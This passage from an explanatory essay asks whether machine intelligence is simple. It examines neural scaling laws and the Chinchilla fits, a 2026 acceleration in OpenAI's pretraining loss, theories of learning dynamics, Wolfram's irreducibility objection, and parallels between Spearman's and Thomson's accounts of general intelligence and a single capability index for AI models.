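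Kaplan, too, thinks computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. The 10^26 operations in a final training run don't include the experiments that went into choosing the recipe. A recipe can be short even if finding it took an enormous search. But until somebody can explain why its particular ingredients work, its shortness supports the comparison with physics less strongly than it first appears from Karpathy's 200 lines.

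## Simple laws of performance and what they say about mechanism

Nobody can yet derive a good recipe for training language models from a few principles, but researchers can often forecast what a given recipe will achieve with a bigger network and more text, because the error falls along a smooth curve. This regularity might have a simple cause, just as Newton's law of gravitation explained the regular orbits that Kepler found, but it doesn't have to. The number of deaths in a large city is much the same from one year to the next, even though people die of hundreds of unrelated things.

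### Five numbers that forecast a network's error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, a physicist by training, and colleagues found that the error of language models falls as a power of their size, their data and the computation spent on them. Some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the formula

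L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average error per token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error added by the network's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited text. The formula has no separate term for computation because N and D determine it, with training taking about 6ND operations. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, so halving the error added by limited text takes about 12 times as much text.

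DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99.

Hoffmann's team could spend roughly the same computation on a network a quarter of the size and nearly five times as much text. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93,

or 1.94 before rounding the terms. They trained this smaller network, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on the great majority of tests.

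Using the 2020 fit, they would have chosen a larger network and less text. According to that fit, the best use of ten times the computation was a network 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas the 2022 fit put both figures at about 3.2. The 2020 curves had looked just as smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that a law will be a good guide to a new case.

The constants are also less certain than their two decimal places imply. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data from a published graph, fitted the same formula, and got 1.82 for E and 0.37 for β. With these values, the formula still predicts a lower error for Chinchilla, but by 0.03 instead of 0.06. E, the supposed floor on the error, changed by more than the predicted difference between the two models.

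Engineers can forecast the error of a network with 70 billion weights using a scaling law with only five constants, and the forecast depends very little on how they divide those weights among layers. A theory of minds would need to be similarly insensitive to detail to resemble physics. Scaling laws are good evidence that a network's average error is insensitive in this way.

### Two ways to get the same curve

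Nobody knows why error falls as a power of model size and the amount of data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidate explanations, and two of them have very different implications for whether intelligence is simple.

One explanation derives the whole curve from a single geometric principle. On this account, learning is like mapping a smooth landscape from scattered measurements. Halving the gaps between measurements takes twice as many measurements on a line, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as many in ten dimensions. If the error shrinks with the square of the gaps, it is proportional to D^(−2/d), where D is the number of measurements and d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary.

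The other explanation does not require the things a network learns to share a common principle. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, some needed far more often than others, and that networks learn the most common ones first. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and all the error comes from skills the network lacks. A network with the ten most common skills then has 5.8 per cent of the original error left, one with 100 has 0.6 per cent, and one with 1,000 has 0.06 per cent. Ten times as many skills leave about a tenth of the error, which is a power law, even though the skills could be as unrelated as spelling and chess.

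On a graph of the average error, the two explanations can look identical. We could tell them apart if one predicted the exponents in advance, but Simon and colleagues report that no existing theory does this reliably for realistic networks. They regard the predictability of the error as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. One may exist, but under the second explanation the simple pattern is in how often people need each skill, and the trained network would still contain a very long list of skills.

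### The faster fall since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict the company's own code before any further training. The measure is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, the same average of −log p that microgpt's training reduces. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

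Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from the losses of 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They did this work, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The ratio is between about four and ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

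If a scaling law's constants stay fixed and computation grows by the same factor every year, the part of the error above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. If that part starts at 0.30 and falls by 20 per cent a year, for example, it drops by 0.060 in the first year, 0.048 in the second and 0.038 in the third.

The law hasn't necessarily failed. It relates error to size and data for one recipe, with no term for time, and a better recipe can have different constants. Under Hoffmann's constants, taking 0.1 off Chinchilla's error would require a network 4.6 times as large and 6.4 times as much text, or about 30 times the computation. A recipe 30 times as efficient would achieve the same reduction with no extra computation, and one six times as efficient would achieve it with five times the computation. OpenAI's graph plots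 loss against time, so it can't distinguish these cases. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same models plotted against the operations used to train them, which would test the law.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The losses fit this explanation, since they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller, partly because its loss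 had kept falling in the earlier years, as Techkoll reports.

The measurement may contribute to the bend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total error on a text is 900. If the text has 1,000 tokens, the average error per token is 0.9, but if a new method splits it into 900 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the text just as well. An uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it would not explain why the loss then began to fall quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the pattern.

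Most likely, OpenAI changed its methods and its scale at about the same time, and the old constants no longer apply. If so, the formula still holds, but it is less like the law of gravitation, which has one constant for everything, and more like Snell's law, which needs a separate measurement for each material.

### Error and ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks the loss is central to understanding AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a network to compress or predict a vast amount of text. If that is right, one simple objective produces most of what the models can do.

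The loss tracks ability to some extent, and Kaplan says it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure the effect of later training, which is how o1 could score much higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports an even larger gap for the later model o3, which scored 149 against GPT-4o's 127.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much ability can grow without any change in the loss, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on each model's loss and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year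 by which the best downloadable models improved. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on code, on web pages or on a mixture of other texts, but it may not hold for the leading companies' own models.

Ivanov also gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in text, but it could be extremely capable.

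Capability scores did not show the sudden acceleration seen in OpenAI's losses. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Progress in this skill could raise test scores in years when the loss hardly moves. So at least two things contribute to ability, and they need not improve together. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Knowing next year's loss exactly would therefore not be enough to predict what the model could do.

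### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think physicists' methods can explain much more than the average error. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts how training proceeds, what representations form inside a network, and how well the trained network performs. It would treat gradients as moving the weights through a space of possibilities, much as forces move objects. They support this view with five lines of evidence.

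The first is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a second weight b, so that its output is abx, and suppose the right answer is sx. The error is ½(s − ab)². If training moves each weight smoothly in the direction that lowers the error, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). Weights that start out equal stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

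du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Biologists use the same equation for a population growing in a limited space. Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks of this type follow a separate copy of this equation for each pattern in the data, if the inputs are suitably uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns. The value of s is the strength of the pattern. Suppose a strong pattern has s = 4, a weak one has s = 1, and both start with u = 0.01. At time 1 the network has learned 88 per cent of the strong pattern and 7 per cent of the weak one. By time 4 it has also learned 97 per cent of the weak one. A network with only one layer, starting from zero, would have learned 63 per cent of each pattern at time 1. The second layer therefore makes the network learn the patterns one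 after the other.

Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, but the example leaves out most of what makes neural networks useful. Multiplying by a and then by b is the same as multiplying once by ab, so adding layers to such a network doesn't let it compute anything that one layer couldn't. Researchers have solved various networks without this restriction, but Simon and colleagues say that each solution covers only part of the behaviour and that no common framework has emerged.

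The second line of evidence comes from theoretical networks with infinitely wide layers. A theorist can describe the whole population of units in such a network while ignoring individual ones, as physicists do with the molecules of a gas. The network's behaviour depends on the scale of its starting weights. In the "lazy" case, its internal representations hardly change during training, and the mathematics is easy. In the "rich" case, it develops new representations, which is much closer to what successful networks do but harder to analyse.

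Third, some measurements follow simple laws. Besides the scaling laws, one example is sharpness, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Near a minimum with sharpness h, a training step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 18, the factor is −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the minimum. If h is 22, the factor is −1.2 and they move further away. The boundary is h = 2/η, which is 20 in this case. When networks of several different designs train on all their data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it.

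The fourth line of evidence is that theory has replaced some of the trial and error in choosing training settings. Theorists worked out how the step size should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same basic settings for a large one. The theory is exact only for infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

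Finally, different systems often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models grow more similar as the models improve. The similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Simon and colleagues also recognise that the shared structure may come from the data. In that case, a theory of neural networks would partly be a theory of images and text, and its simplicity would come from theirs.

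Simon and colleagues disagree with people who think neural networks are too complicated for any theory. They argue that few complicated systems are so easy to inspect, since researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every weight at every step. They add that a theory need not describe everything, and that one as detailed as the network itself would be useless. It can concentrate on averages and leave the meaning of particular circuits to the researchers who take trained networks apart, whose work Simon and colleagues compare to biology.

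This reply makes a theory of learning more plausible, but it also means that people who expect minds to be complicated are right about a good deal. Learning mechanics, if it succeeds completely, will explain why a network's error falls as it does and which kinds of pattern the network learns first, but it won't give a short account of what the network has learned about French or chemistry. Simon and colleagues also admit that theory still plays little part in how people train networks day to day.

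### Wolfram's objection

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram doubts that there can be a general science of machine learning. His reason is computational irreducibility, his term for cases in which there is no faster way to find out what a process will do than to run it step by step. He argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training searches through complicated computations until it finds one that happens to give the right results, rather than building an orderly mechanism.

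He supports this with systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of cells that each follow one of two fixed rules. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would survive for exactly 50 steps and then die out. His program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept every change that didn't make the result worse. Different random choices led to quite different solutions, most of them with no recognisable plan. A person can solve the problem by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but the program normally did not find this solution. Wolfram also trained similar grids to compute a simple mathematical function, which took 50,000 random changes in one case, and again could not identify a mechanism.

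These experiments are a good reason not to assume that a system with a simple job does it in a simple way, but they don't establish that large neural networks work like the grids. Wolfram changed one rule at random and checked the result, whereas gradients give a direction for changing every weight at once. And the network that learned to add on a clock face developed a mechanism that people can write down.

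His objection also applies mainly to the details of particular solutions. Nobody could predict how each molecule in a gas will move, but the gas's pressure follows a simple law. Wolfram's grids are similarly regular, because almost every training run produced a grid that computed the function accurately, however different the grids were inside. A theorist could try to explain how often training succeeds and how long it takes without understanding any single grid.

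Wolfram allows for "limited pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. Simon and colleagues could accept this description of their programme and reply that physics consists of such pockets too. They and Wolfram disagree about how much of machine learning is reducible, and neither general argument can settle that question. So far, researchers have found laws for the average error and for sharpness, but Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale measurements don't seem to follow any simple, general law.

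### One factor or a thousand abilities

Psychologists faced a similar problem much earlier. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects as different as Classics and mathematics. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. Spearman proposed that every score depends partly on a general factor, g, and partly on something specific to the test. If so, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g.

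Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small abilities, and each person has a fifty-fifty chance of having each one, independently of the rest. Test A draws on 640 of them, test B on 490, test C on 360 and test D on 250, all picked at random. A person's score is the number of relevant abilities that he or she has. Two tests correlate because they share some abilities, and the correlation is

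number of shared abilities / √(abilities in the first test × abilities in the second).

For comparison, suppose that in Spearman's model the four tests have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with g.

| Tests | Spearman's model | Abilities shared on average | Thomson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 314 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 160 | 0.40 |
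| B and C | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176 | 0.42 |
| B and D | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 122.5 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 90 | 0.30 |

The correlations are identical, so no analysis of them could show which model is true. A statistician would extract one general factor in both cases. In Thomson's model, that factor measures how many of the 1,000 abilities a person has. This number is real and useful, since it correlates at 0.8 with test A and would help an employer predict other scores. But no part of the mind corresponds to it, just as no single disease corresponds to a city's death rate.

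Thomson's model can produce correlations as high as 0.56 only if each test draws on about half of all the abilities or more, which is hard to believe of, say, a vocabulary test and a puzzle with coloured blocks. A defender could reply that only the abilities involved in taking tests count, such as following instructions and concentrating. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another possibility, that abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child who reads well, for instance, learns more from a mathematics book. This too produces a general factor without a general mechanism.

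### A single scale for AI models

Language models show a similar pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put models and tests on one scale, using the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the capability of the model, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a(c − d) is 2, it scores 88 per cent, and if it is −2, it scores 12 per cent. For 100 models and 40 tests, the method replaces up to 4,000 scores with 180 numbers, one for each model and two for each test. It also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

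Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of about 159. A good fit is evidence that one number summarises the scores well, but the index itself is not evidence that a single capacity exists, because the method assumes one scale. The summary is also incomplete. In 2025 Greg Burnham, also at Epoch AI, found a second pattern that he called "Claudiness", because Claude models did relatively well at carrying out long tasks and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

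Differences in training give us reason to expect a strong general factor among AI models. Models from different years differ greatly in how much computation, text and later training went into them, and more of these tends to raise every score. Similarly, shoe size correlates closely with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. The factor could therefore measure how much training a model has had. A single reasoning mechanism that improved with training would produce such a factor, but so would thousands of separate skills that improved together.

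Kendra Chilson and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is one unified capacity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that reducing this to a single quantity requires arbitrary choices. Suppose that one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in finding its way around a building, while another scores 60 and 80. Both average 70 if the two skills count equally, so which system ranks higher depends on which skill is given more weight. Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence has the same difficulty, because the weight of each environment depends on the choice of programming language.

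Human abilities vary together in familiar ways, so we can usually infer a good deal about a person's abilities from a few examples. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be stranger, with superhuman performance in some areas and errors in others that few people would make. If they are right, we can't conclude from a foolish mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ test score that it has any.

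Their argument is compatible with the index's success, since a number can predict most test scores without being what intelligence consists of. It also leaves open whether intelligence has a simple source. One short learning program could produce very uneven abilities if its training data covered some subjects much better than others.

Thomson's model suggests how researchers might look for the mechanism. In the model, removing the 410 abilities that test A uses and test C does not would lower the average score on A by nearly two thirds without changing the score on C. If a single mechanism produced the general factor instead, damaging it would lower the scores on all four tests. Nobody can do this experiment on people, but researchers can switch off chosen parts of a trained network and retest it.
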